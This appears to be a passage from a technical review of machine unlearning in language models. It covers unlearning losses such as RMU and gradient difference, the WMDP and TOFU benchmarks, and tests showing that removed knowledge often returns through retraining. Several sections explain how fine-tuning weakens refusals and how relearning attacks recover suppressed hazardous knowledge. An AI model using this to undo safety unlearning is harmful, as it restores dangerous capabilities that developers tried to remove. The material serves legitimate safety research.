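$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

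The change on the left replaces the first number with zero, and no later layer can recover the original number from this layer's output. The change on the right flips the number's sign. This may ruin the model's answers just as thoroughly, but flipping the sign back repairs them completely. Both changes have rank 1, and the one that erases the number is half the size of the one that flips its sign.

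### Abilities lost by accident

Fine-tuning often damages abilities that nobody meant to change, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The training loss is computed only on the new data, so nothing stops an update from disturbing weights that other abilities use. This forgetting is useful evidence about removal because the training was not designed to hide any abilities.

In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct separately on each of seven tasks. They then gave each of the 14 resulting models nine tests on other subjects. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least three percentage points and 55 rose by at least three. In the worst case, training Qwen on medical exam questions cut its mathematics score on GSM8K from 93.0% to 1.1%.

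To repair the damage, they subtracted the base weights (here, those of the model before fine-tuning) from the fine-tuned ones and split the difference $\Delta$ for each matrix into rank-1 pieces of decreasing size $s_i$:

$$\Delta = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Random noise produces many pieces of modest size, while a consistent signal in the training data should produce a few large ones. Abro and Tahir kept only the pieces above a threshold (about 2.9 times the median size for a square matrix) and added them back to the base weights. The procedure uses no data or training.

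On average, the method recovered 81% of the lost points, and the models kept 97% of their accuracy on the new task. The mathematics score rose back to about 82%. Simply averaging the base and fine-tuned weights recovered 76% of the lost points and kept the same 97% of accuracy on the new task, but lost more of the accidental improvements.

The repair also partly restored the model's refusals of harmful requests. Fine-tuning Llama on a harmless test of pronoun understanding lowered the share of harmful requests it refused from 88% to 75.5%, and the repair raised it to 84%. Post-training had taught the model to refuse, and further training on an unrelated subject was enough to weaken that behavior.

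*Spectral Unforgetting* shows that much of the damage can be separated from the new skill. But the repair drops pieces of the fine-tuning update and so restores the base weights in those places, which means it does not show that the fine-tuned weights still contained the mathematical ability. Dropping the whole update would restore the original model exactly. The fall to 1.1% may also partly reflect format, since a model trained on multiple-choice questions might answer a sum with a letter.

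Retraining is a better test of what the damaged weights contain, because it doesn't use the old weights. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, trained a network with half a million weights for 20,000 steps to copy, reverse and sort digits and to do a kind of addition. They then trained it on just one of these tasks for another 10,000 steps, by which point accuracy on the worst-affected other task had fallen by 56 to 95 percentage points. Finally, they trained it on the original mixture again for up to 100 steps. Sorting accuracy, which had fallen to about 6%, rose to 30%.

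The network recovered some of its sorting ability quickly, within 100 steps. To estimate how much of this was the old ability returning rather than new learning, we would need to compare it with a network that had never learned to sort and was given the same 100 steps of training.

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko mainly studied the path the weights take as a model recovers a forgotten task. For each task, they found the few directions that its training updates mostly follow. If sorting, one of the tasks, had a fixed set of directions, its recovery should stay within them. In adapters trained on two small versions of GPT-2, the directions measured just before recovery accounted for about 15% of the total movement, and those measured before forgetting accounted for under 2%. The directions spanned by the first ten recovery steps accounted for 77%. Some of that overlap is automatic because those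 steps are part of the movement, but if recovery had taken 50 equal steps, all at right angles to each other, the first ten would have accounted for 20%.

The path by which further training restores a capability is therefore fairly simple, but it changes direction along the way. A method that blocks the capability's directions, as measured beforehand, may leave this path open. It is unclear how much of this holds for large models. In a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, the training updates occupied fewer directions than random noise did under the same measurement, but in one with 7 billion, the two were indistinguishable.

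### Random changes that improve a model

The most surprising claim about the weights near a pretrained model comes from Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*. They added random noise to all the weights of a model, without any training, and found that many of the altered models did better on particular tasks. They measured the chance of improving the score $s$ by at least a margin $m$:

$$\delta(m) = \Pr_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\left[\,s(\theta + \epsilon) \geq s(\theta) + m\,\right]$$

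In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, this chance rose with model size. The changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt performance on others. Gan and Isola concluded that a large pretrained model is surrounded by many nearby settings of its weights that specialize in different tasks.

They also turned the finding into a method that generates up to 5,000 noisy copies of a model, scores each on a small set of examples, keeps the best 50 and combines their answers by vote. Across tests of mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry, the method mostly matched or beat reinforcement learning with the same amount of training computation, although the reinforcement-learning models were tested on single answers, without voting. The method achieved almost nothing on networks without pretraining.

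Some of the gain from fine-tuning came from better-formatted answers. On GSM8K, a fine-tuned model with 3 billion weights scored 86.7%. Of that score, 19.0 points came from problems the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong.

It seems odd that random search works at all with billions of weights. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko explain it with a short calculation. Let $a$ be the direction in which the score improves fastest, with a length equal to the slope. If the score changes in proportion to small changes in the weights, noise $\epsilon$ changes it by $a \cdot \epsilon$, which has a standard deviation of $\sigma \lVert a \rVert$ however many weights there are. The best of $N$ tries then improves the score by roughly

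$$\sigma \lVert a \rVert \sqrt{2 \ln N}$$

Under the same assumption, about half of all random changes help a little, so finding many small improvements doesn't necessarily mean there are specialists nearby. But the assumption holds only for very small noise. In a model with half a billion weights, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko found that it held best at $\sigma$ of about 0.0001. Gan and Isola measured their densities at a much larger $\sigma$, 0.005, so the calculation may not apply to the larger improvements.

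A more direct challenge came in October 2026 from *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues), which reproduced the gains and then got similar ones without changing the weights. Each variant has its own set of random numbers, one for each token, and adds them to the token scores throughout. The selection and the vote stay as before. On a set of competition mathematics problems, this raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 63.3% to 81.3%, while the same number of random weight changes raised it to 74.7%. With 5,000 variants each, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was better in three.

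Dufour and colleagues attribute the gains to variety, selection and voting. Their results don't rule out useful structure near the weights, but the success of Gan and Isola's method is no longer good evidence for it. Neither team started from an unlearned model, so their experiments don't show that random changes would restore a capability that someone had tried to remove.

### When fine-tuning builds something new

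In some of the experiments by Jain and colleagues, fine-tuning did more than add a wrapper around existing capabilities. When the shortcut was unreliable and the learning rate was higher, networks with almost no earlier training in counting "b" learned to count it properly. In the networks built with Tracr, researchers can see which letters the computation uses. After gentle fine-tuning, these networks still used "a", although their task was now to count "b". This changed only when the learning rate was higher and the data offered no shortcut.

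Boursier and Flammarion (2026) prove in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* that fine-tuning can add a feature to a network. Their task depends on $m + 1$ features of the input, and the network has already learned $m$ of them. If the output weights adapt much faster than the hidden ones, fine-tuning finds the missing feature and leaves the others unchanged. The number of examples it needs grows with the number of input dimensions but not with $m$. A network that starts from random weights can't learn the task from that many examples.

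The proof covers networks with two layers and features at right angles to one another, which are very different from language models. Still, it shows that a network can build new features while keeping its old ones.

The counting networks are also a poor model of some kinds of knowledge. They had few capabilities, and the fine-tuning data made it easy to reuse one of them. A wrapper of 15 neurons may be enough to block letter counting, but blocking a whole subject such as virology may take a much larger change. But deletion may also be harder in a large model if the model holds the same knowledge in several places.

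The learning rate may matter more than model size. Boursier and Flammarion note that training all layers at the same rate can substantially alter the pretrained features, and in the counting experiments a probe found less of the old capability after fine-tuning at the higher rate. Jain and colleagues limited their claims to fine-tuning at rates 10 to 1,000 times lower than in pretraining, which are common when adapting a model. Unlearning can use higher rates, and its loss can penalise the unwanted capability directly.

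## How unlearning algorithms work

Ordinary fine-tuning damages old capabilities by accident. An unlearning algorithm targets one capability on purpose and adds a second loss to protect the rest. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, give the usual form as a weighted sum of the two, which needs only one weight:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

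Minimizing the forget term pushes the weights toward failure on the forget set, however the method defines failure. Minimizing the retain term pushes them toward preserving the model's original behaviour on the retain set. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how much forgetting a developer will give up to avoid a given amount of damage. Neither term depends on where in the network the knowledge is stored. Text outside both sets doesn't affect the loss either, so what happens to the model's knowledge of that text depends on the side effects of the updates.

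### Four definitions of forgetting

Gradient difference uses the pretraining loss for both terms and reverses the sign of the first. Lee and colleagues give it with $\alpha = 1$:

$$L = -L_{\text{CE}}(\text{forget set}) + L_{\text{CE}}(\text{retain set})$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the pretraining loss. Reversing its sign pushes the right token's score down instead of up. The push still has size $1-p$, so it grows as the model gets worse, from 0.1 at a probability of 0.9 to almost 1 near zero. It never stops, because $-\log p$ has no upper limit, so the developer has to choose when to end the training. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) list unbounded forgetting among the main ways unlearning goes wrong in *BLADE*. A popular variant, negative preference optimisation (NPO), weakens the push as forgetting proceeds, but they note that the push never reaches zero.

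Reversing the sign moves the weights along a new path instead of retracing the original training, which leaves the underlying representations largely intact, as Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*. Gradient difference can change any weight in the network without requiring a change in any particular one.

Entropy maximisation asks the model to be as uncertain as possible about the forget set. The entropy $H(p)$ measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the $V$ tokens of its vocabulary, and its highest possible value is $\log_2 V$ bits. One way to write the forget term for a token is

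$$L_{\text{forget}} = \log_2 V - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{i} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

This term does have a minimum. It reaches zero when all tokens are equally likely, which for a vocabulary of 128,000 means an entropy of 17 bits. The push shrinks on the way there but disappears only at exact uniformity, so training keeps disturbing shared weights for the sake of tokens that the model can no longer predict. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues therefore cut the loss off at a fraction $\tau$ of the maximum:

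$$L_{\text{forget}} = \max\left(0,\ \tau \log_2 V - H(p)\right)$$

If $\tau$ is 0.8, a token stops contributing once its entropy passes 13.6 bits. Like gradient difference, entropy maximisation can in principle change every weight, and it constrains only the output. Its target also differs from real ignorance, because a model that had never read about viruses would still predict a noun or an adjective after "the". A network that produces noise on virology and normal English elsewhere has to distinguish the two, so it must keep at least enough knowledge to detect the subject.

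Representation misdirection, or RMU, works on the network's internal activity. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They draw a random direction $u$ of length 1 and keep it fixed, then choose a layer $\ell$ and a large number $c$. If $h_\theta(t)$ is the activity at that layer for token $t$, and $h_0(t)$ is the activity in a frozen copy of the original model, the two terms are

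$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{t \in \text{forget}}\,\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{t \in \text{retain}}\,\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2$$

Every token of a biology paper should thus produce the same large, meaningless activity, which later layers can't process, while ordinary text produces the activity it did before. The gradient from the forget set shrinks as the activity approaches $c\,u$ and is zero once it gets there. Training updates only layer $\ell$ and the two before it. Zephyr-7B, one of the models originally tested, has 32 layers, so 29 of them keep their old weights. Li and colleagues concede that RMU may therefore hide knowledge more than it removes it.

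Dang and colleagues tested what the target vector contributes. In one version, the target for each token was its original activity plus a large multiple of a random vector. A layer that matched this target exactly would still carry all the original information, shifted by a constant that anyone could subtract. Yet Zephyr-7B's accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 54.4% to 25.6%, about the level of guessing. When they instead removed the part of the activity along a random direction, accuracy fell only to 50.2%. Swamping the original activity was evidently enough to lower accuracy to near guessing, even though the training target did not require the layer to delete any information.

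Training on false answers is the simplest of the four methods. For a question $x$, the developer picks a wrong answer $\tilde{y}$ and fine-tunes the model to give it:

$$L_{\text{forget}} = -\log p_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x)$$

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) compares a method of this kind, RIA, with gradient difference and RMU. In RIA, the push on each option equals the gap between the model's probability for it and the share of training examples that use it as the answer. If a question has three wrong options and each is used equally often, the push stops when each has a probability of one third and the right option has none. Training can change any weight, but the old association can stay as strong as before if the false ones outscore it. The resulting model again differs from an ignorant one, which would pick the right option a quarter of the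 time. If a model avoided the right option on questions that were not in the training data, that would suggest it still had the knowledge.

### Why a loss on outputs accepts a shallow change

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question a probability of 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1. Lowering that answer's score, or logit, by 10 divides the odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000:

$$p = \frac{9\,e^{-10}}{1 + 9\,e^{-10}} \approx 0.0004$$

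The loss on the answer rises from 0.15 to 11.3 bits, and on any test of outputs the model has forgotten it.

A small edit to the last layer can do this without affecting other text. That layer computes the answer's score as $w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the final activity and $w$ is the row of weights for that answer. Suppose $h$ has a component of size 1 along some direction $a$ whenever the text is about the forbidden topic, and none otherwise. Now replace $w$ by $w - 10a$:

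$$(w - 10a)\cdot h = w \cdot h - 10\,(a \cdot h)$$

On the forbidden topic, the score drops by 10. On the retain set, $a \cdot h$ is zero, so nothing changes and the retain term does not penalize the edit, whatever the value of $\alpha$. Everything that computed the answer is still in place, and adding $10a$ back to one row of weights restores the probability of 0.9.

A loss on outputs depends on the weights only through the probabilities they produce, so blocking a fact can lower the loss as much as erasing the fact. Gradient difference keeps changing the weights after the answer has become improbable, but lowering the answer's score by another 10 along the same direction reduces its loss as much as erasure would. RMU has the same weakness at an earlier layer, since its loss depends only on the activations there.

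Real unlearning rarely makes such a localized edit, because the gradient passes back through the whole network and usually changes many layers a little. The calculation shows only that the loss can be minimized without removing the computation behind the answer.

### WMDP and the results of 2024

Li and colleagues published RMU together with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), the standard test for unlearning hazardous knowledge. WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. A public list of dangerous facts would help attackers, so experts wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of such facts. To check that these questions were a good proxy, the researchers also tested Zephyr-7B on 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. The model's accuracy was similar on the withheld and public questions, both before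 and after unlearning.

A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score is weaker evidence of danger because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

Li and colleagues used a forget set consisting of the biology papers behind the questions and documents on cyberattacks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Their retain set was general text from Wikipedia. They did not train on the questions themselves. They also did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they were unsure the benefit would justify the damage. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where guessing scores 25. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of 57 academic and professional subjects, and LLMU, SCRUB and SSD are earlier unlearning methods.

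| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 |
| after LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 44.7 |
| after SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 51.2 |
| after SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| after RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 |
| Yi-34B, original | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 |
| after RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 70.6 |

RMU was a large advance for 2024. The older methods lowered general-knowledge scores by 7 to 17 points and still preserved most of the cybersecurity score, while RMU reduced accuracy on both subjects to near chance and lowered general-knowledge scores by only one or two points. Later retraining recovered most of the accuracy lost on the two subjects.

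### Which methods lead in 2026

No method leads on every test in 2026, and on WMDP the ranking depends partly on who ran the comparison. NSRU, from *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026), has the best balance between forgetting and keeping other abilities. It lowered biology accuracy from 63.6% to 27.3%, while MMLU fell from 57.7% to 56.5% and the MMLU subjects closest to biology fell from 64.9% to 63.9%. In the same comparison, RMU reduced MMLU to 23%, which is no better than guessing, but Li and colleagues reported 57.1% for RMU on a model with almost the same starting scores. The new comparison probably used poor settings for RMU, so the gap it shows between the two methods is unreliable. Compared with RMU's original figures, NSRU is about four points better at forgetting biology and about equal on MMLU.

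Other comparisons put RMU near the top. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that its method, UUE, scores lower than RMU on WMDP and slightly higher on MMLU, for two models with 8 and 34 billion weights. On the cybersecurity questions, *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) combines forgetting and MMLU into one score and reports 0.674 for its best variant, against 0.677 for RMU's published result. RMU is two years old and already comes within a few points of guessing on WMDP, so later methods have little room to improve on that test.

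The methods rank differently when the answers themselves are rated. In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026), a method called TRU scored 6.56 for how well the model declined hazardous biology questions, compared with 2.89 for RMU and zero for gradient difference. RMU did better on retained material, scoring 5.86 for logic against TRU's 2.88. These ratings are hard to interpret, though, because the original model scored only 3.64 for logic, and a method meant to preserve ability should hardly raise that score so much. TRU also does poorly in the NSRU comparison, where the model scores 28% on MMLU after unlearning.

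TOFU tests the removal of knowledge that is easier to define. Researchers fine-tune a model on the biographies of 200 invented authors, then try to remove a "forget set" of 1% to 10% of those biographies. On a model with one billion weights, BLADE, the method by Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, leads with a combined score of at least 0.80 for all three sizes of forget set. On a model with three billion weights, another method, PDU, is narrowly ahead for two of the three sizes. BLADE also leads on MUSE Books, which tests whether a model can be made to forget Harry Potter, while PDU leads on the companion test with news articles.

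BLADE alternates several training steps on the retain set with one forgetting step. It also replaces the fixed weight $\alpha$ with one that rises quickly when the retain loss exceeds a limit and falls back slowly. It makes all its changes in an adapter. Switching the adapter off restores the original model, which Toufikuzzaman and colleagues count as an advantage. This makes it easy for a developer to undo a mistake, but it also means that the leading method on this test leaves all the original weights unchanged.

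On TOFU, the oracle, a model retrained without the smallest forget set, gets a combined score of only 0.655, well below BLADE's. It still gives the right answers some probability, because a model can guess parts of a biography it hasn't seen, and the score penalises this. A method can therefore score higher by making the model worse at these questions than one that never saw the biographies.

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SUITE, the most demanding of these tests for real facts learned in pretraining. One of its topics is the Challenger disaster of 1986, split into 25 facts. A direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. A reverse question asks which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, and an indirect one refers to "the disaster of January 1986". Each comes in 15 wordings, and a fact counts as forgotten only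 if no wording gets the model to reveal it.

The paper's own method, JensUn++, which trains the model to decline to answer, left none of the 25 facts accessible in a Llama model with three billion weights. Accuracy on the retained questions fell only from 51.1% to 50.5%. After unlearning with RMU, direct questions recovered 8% of the facts, but reverse questions recovered 96%.

The ranking differs again for small models trained on narrow tasks. When Lee and colleagues tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction, entropy maximisation left 1.3% accuracy on multiplication and division and 80% on addition and subtraction, compared with 6.8% and 62% for RMU. Results for a similar kind of target are therefore a better guide to choosing a method than any overall ranking. All of these rankings are also based on model outputs, and Shankar and colleagues conclude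 that such tests measure suppression well but cannot certify removal.

### Damage to what the model should keep

Any unlearning method can remove more of the targeted knowledge by doing more damage to the rest of what the model knows, so a fair comparison tests methods at the same level of damage. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* sets the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained questions falls by no more than 5%, then repeats the comparison with looser limits.

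The choice of retained questions matters as much as the limit. RMU lost one point on MMLU overall, but Li and colleagues found that accuracy dropped greatly in virology and computer security, the subjects nearest to the forget sets, while it held up in college biology and college computer science. If two of 57 equally weighted subjects lost 30 points each, the average would fall by only about one point.

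A retain set of unrelated texts fails to protect neighbouring subjects such as virology, but adding harmless virology texts can prevent the forgetting. Li and colleagues had collected such texts but got better forgetting with general Wikipedia articles, because related texts tended to teach the model what it had just unlearned. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) tested a modified RMU with the related texts and found that it hardly worked at any layer. The paper reports an average single-word overlap of 20.8% between the biology texts to forget and those to keep. For the shared words, RMU has to push the model's activations toward different targets depending on context.

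Peleg and colleagues show that other methods work better with close retain data. They first applied gradient difference using an existing dataset that does not mark the boundary of the topic in detail. Accuracy on general knowledge fell from 86% to 64%. On questions with the same form as the forbidden ones, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres, it fell from 36% to 6%. On questions that only shared a word with the topic, such as the depth of the Challenger Deep in the Pacific, it fell from 70% to 42%. On questions about the Challenger shuttle's earlier history, it fell from 44% to zero, and even JensUn++ left the model unable to answer any of these.

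They then repeated the training with SUITE's own data, which include examples of each kind of harmless question. Average accuracy on retained questions after gradient difference rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, so much of the damage had come from the data rather than the loss. But to build such data, someone has to anticipate which harmless questions are at risk, which is easier for a narrow topic like one shuttle accident than for a broad field like virology.

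Standard benchmarks would miss many of these failures. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found that 82% of 72 unlearning papers from 2024 used separate forget and retain questions with little connection between them. Ordinary users mix topics, and *BLUR* (2025) imitates this by replacing one wrong option in each MMLU question with a keyword from the forget set. The right answer is still there and the new option should be easy to reject, but RMU's accuracy fell from 61% to 50%. This is probably because the keyword triggers the misdirection, and the resulting noise disrupts the model's processing of the whole question.

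This may also help explain why RMU struggles with reverse questions, which leave out the topic's name and so contain less to trigger the misdirection. It can't be the full explanation, because RMU still failed on reverse questions after Peleg and colleagues included some in its training.

Gradient ascent, which is gradient difference without the retain term, rose slightly on the same test, from 57.8% to 58.5%. *BLUR* suggests that it had made the forbidden words improbable, so the model was less likely to choose the option containing one. The methods rank differently when a single prompt combines a forbidden question with a harmless one. *RA$^2$* (2026) measures how much of the original model's harmless answer remains in the reply, relative to how much the original model itself keeps on such prompts. The method of the same name keeps 70%, RMU 54% and gradient difference only about 9%.

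## Tests of whether unlearned knowledge is still in the weights

A relearning test can teach a model the answer it is meant to uncover. Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn the year the World Health Organization was founded, and a tester then fine-tunes the model on a sentence that gives the year as 1948. If the model now answers "1948", it may have recovered the old fact or learned it again from the tester's sentence.

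The tester can avoid this problem by retraining the model on some of the unlearned facts and asking about others. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger build a test on this idea and define what it is meant to detect.

### A criterion for absence

The definition compares two possible worlds. In ours, the World Health Organization began in 1948, while in the other it began in 1949 and every document gives that year. Someone trains the same model in each world and then applies the same unlearning method. The method has removed the fact if nobody could tell from the final weights which world the model came from. The weights may still differ because training is partly random, but the differences must not depend on the founding year.

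Let $Y$ be the right answer, $\theta$ the weights after training, and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Removal then requires

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the weights reduces uncertainty about the answer:

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid U(\theta))$$

If both years are equally likely beforehand, the uncertainty $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. If someone who examines the weights can name the right year 90% of the time, at most 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the weights contain at least 0.53 bits about the answer.

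A model that always rejects 1948 also fails this criterion, because anyone who knew that it did so could infer that 1948 is the answer. Gradient difference can leave this kind of trace in the weights even as it hides the answer.

The criterion applies only to questions whose answers are practically impossible to guess. No unlearning method should have to remove the general knowledge that rules out the organisation being a million years old, and that knowledge doesn't help anyone choose between 1948 and 1949 as its founding year.

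Nobody can calculate this mutual information for a large model, because that would require training the model many times in both worlds. An attack that recovers the answers shows that the mutual information is above zero, but a failed attack doesn't show that it is zero, since a better attack might succeed.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger start with independent facts. Learning that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, for example, doesn't help anyone guess when Pac-Man came out. They split the facts at random into a set $T$ for retraining and a set $V$ for testing, and the developer has to make the model unlearn both. An attacker with the unlearned weights and the facts in $T$ tries to recover the facts in $V$. Since $T$ contains almost no information about $V$, any correct answers about $V$ beyond lucky guesses must come from the weights.

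In symbols, the developer looks for the method

$$U^* = \arg\min_U\, \max_A\; \mathbb{E}_{T,V}\left[\,\text{Acc}_V\big(A_T(U_{T \cup V}(\theta))\big)\right]$$

The attacker chooses the attack $A$ that maximizes accuracy on $V$, averaged over random splits, and the developer chooses the method $U$ that minimizes this maximum. In practice, Deeb and Roger use one attack, fine-tuning the unlearned model on $T$. If unlearning gave the model a general tendency to withhold such facts, fine-tuning on $T$ should weaken that tendency for $V$ too.

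Deeb and Roger tested three sets of facts from pretraining. The first consists of major twentieth-century events and their years. The second groups the subjects in MMLU into ten fields that share little information. The third comes from WMDP, which they filtered heavily because many of its questions overlap. They also excluded questions that test a skill, such as working out which inputs make a program return a certain value. They kept 785 of the 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity.

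Each run used 628 questions for retraining and 157 for testing. The experiments applied gradient difference, RMU and training on false answers to Llama-3-8B, limiting damage to retained questions to 5%. The unlearning data were plain sentences, while the retraining and test data were multiple-choice questions, so a change that affected only one format would not look like forgetting.

After retraining, every unlearned model reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy on the held-out facts. The retraining data did not contain those facts, so most of them must still have been in the weights.

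Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the years so strongly that accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%, retraining brought back most of the forgotten years. Retraining also often worked when the unlearning loss had no retain term. Gradient descent therefore often seems to find shallow changes even without the retain set, which the argument about suppression relied on.

The test could miss facts that a model suppresses one by one, because recovering one would not help recover the others. To check this, Deeb and Roger taught Llama a set of invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% of the questions correctly. They then made it unlearn some of the birthdays by training only the second half, with other invented birthdays as the retain set. The first half therefore still contained the facts, and the second half had to suppress them for some names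 but not others. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and was 82% on the retained ones. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%.

The test can therefore detect facts that are known to be hidden, at least in this artificial setup. It also worked on a model treated with RepNoise, a method for making models resist fine-tuning, though this took a wider search for a suitable learning rate. The test doesn't extend to skills such as coding, which can't be split into independent halves because practising one half teaches some of the other.

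### What an 88% recovery means

Deeb and Roger calculate the recovery rate as

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining}}$$

The original model is retrained as well because practice with the question format might also raise its score. But the recovery rate formula doesn't subtract correct guesses. On questions with four options, a model that knows none of the answers gets 25% right by guessing. If the original model gets 60%, the guessing model's recovery rate is 25/60, or 42%, even though it has recovered no knowledge.

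Subtracting the guesses from both accuracies, $a_u$ for the unlearned model and $a_o$ for the original, gives a scale that starts at zero:

$$\frac{a_u - 25}{a_o - 25}$$

If the original accuracy was 60%, a recovery rate of 88% means that the unlearned model scored 52.8%, which is a recovery of 79% on the corrected scale. If the original accuracy was only 40%, the corrected figure is 68%. The published rate therefore overstates the recovery, but most of the knowledge came back in either case.

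### Birthdays that did not come back

The result was different for the fourth set of facts, which paired random names with random years of birth. Llama could not have learned these pairs in pretraining, so Deeb and Roger first fine-tuned it on them. They then applied the same unlearning methods and ran the same test. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on false answers.

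A recovery rate of 35% is close to what a model with no knowledge of the birthdays would score. If the model knew nearly all the birthdays before unlearning, that rate corresponds to an accuracy of about 35%. Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never learned the birthdays, and its highest accuracy was 31.2%. That figure probably slightly overstates what the model knew, because they tried several settings and kept the best result.

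An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite, that retraining recovered the unlearned facts. Its dataset accidentally contained a few names that appeared more than once with different birthdays. After a reviewer for ICLR, a machine learning conference, asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and retraining no longer recovered most of the facts unlearned with two of the three methods. An appendix describes the error but does not explain why a few duplicates had such a large effect.

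The corrected result is some of the best evidence that unlearning can remove facts from a language model's weights. The model, methods and test were the same as for the pretrained facts, so the difference must come from the facts themselves or from how the model learned them. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which later training can easily reverse. They warn that tests using facts taught by fine-tuning may make unlearning look more robust than it is for pretrained knowledge. That would affect TOFU, which also uses fine-tuning to teach facts about invented authors. But Deeb and Roger had only one dataset of facts taught by fine-tuning.

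The birthdays differ from pretrained facts in other ways. They are arbitrary, so a model may store each one separately, without links to other facts. This can't be the whole explanation, because the exact year of an event is often nearly as arbitrary, and the years came back. The invented birthdays also each appear in a few short sentences, while a famous event appears in thousands of documents, in many wordings and surrounded by related facts.

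### How the training text presents a fact

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, tested whether presentation matters. They fine-tuned several models, including Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B, on facts about fictional people, and changed only how the text expressed them. They then used two unlearning methods. One was gradient ascent. The other fine-tunes a copy of the model until it overfits the forget set, then subtracts a multiple $\alpha$ of the resulting change from the original weights:

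$$\theta_{\text{unlearn}} = \theta - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{overfit}} - \theta)$$

They varied the strength of each method and compared the whole range of trade-offs between forgetting and retaining.

Facts were harder to unlearn when the training text gave them in three wordings and the retained facts in only one, and easier when the reverse was true. Unlearning worked better overall when all the facts had three wordings than when all had one. Wu and colleagues had expected this might happen, since earlier work suggests that varied wording leads a model to organise its knowledge in a more structured way.

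Unlearning was harder when a passage mixed facts to be removed with facts to be kept. One example was a short biography that gave a man's birth year, his job as an airline pilot and the names of his relatives. Removing one of these facts while keeping the others was difficult. It was easier when each fact had its own sentence, and unlearning the whole passage was also easier than unlearning one fact from it.

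Most pretraining text mixes facts in this way, which could help explain why pretrained facts resist unlearning. Varied wording is a less convincing explanation, because pretraining presents both wanted and unwanted facts in many wordings, and that combination helped unlearning in the experiment. However, Wu and colleagues measured the probability that a model completes a fact correctly and did not retrain the models afterwards. Their results show which facts are easier to suppress, and these may not be the ones that are easier to remove.

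They also worked only with fine-tuned models and left pretraining to future work. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could scatter invented birthdays through the pretraining text, some in isolated sentences and some in ordinary biographies, then unlearn the birthdays and run Deeb and Roger's test.

### Recovery from harmless text

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker who has none of the forgotten facts can recover them by retraining the model on related but harmless text. The researchers had a small model, Phi-1.5, unlearn ten of the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark. They then chose one book by each author and retrained the model only on text that did not mention that book. When asked about one author's famous books, the unlearned model made up the title "Tensor Law". After retraining on questions that mentioned only a different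 book, it correctly answered "Le Petit Sultan".

In one test, researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the Harry Potter novels and related discussions, made it unlearn them, and retrained it on excerpts without the words "Hermione" or "Granger". After this retraining, the model could again name Hermione Granger.

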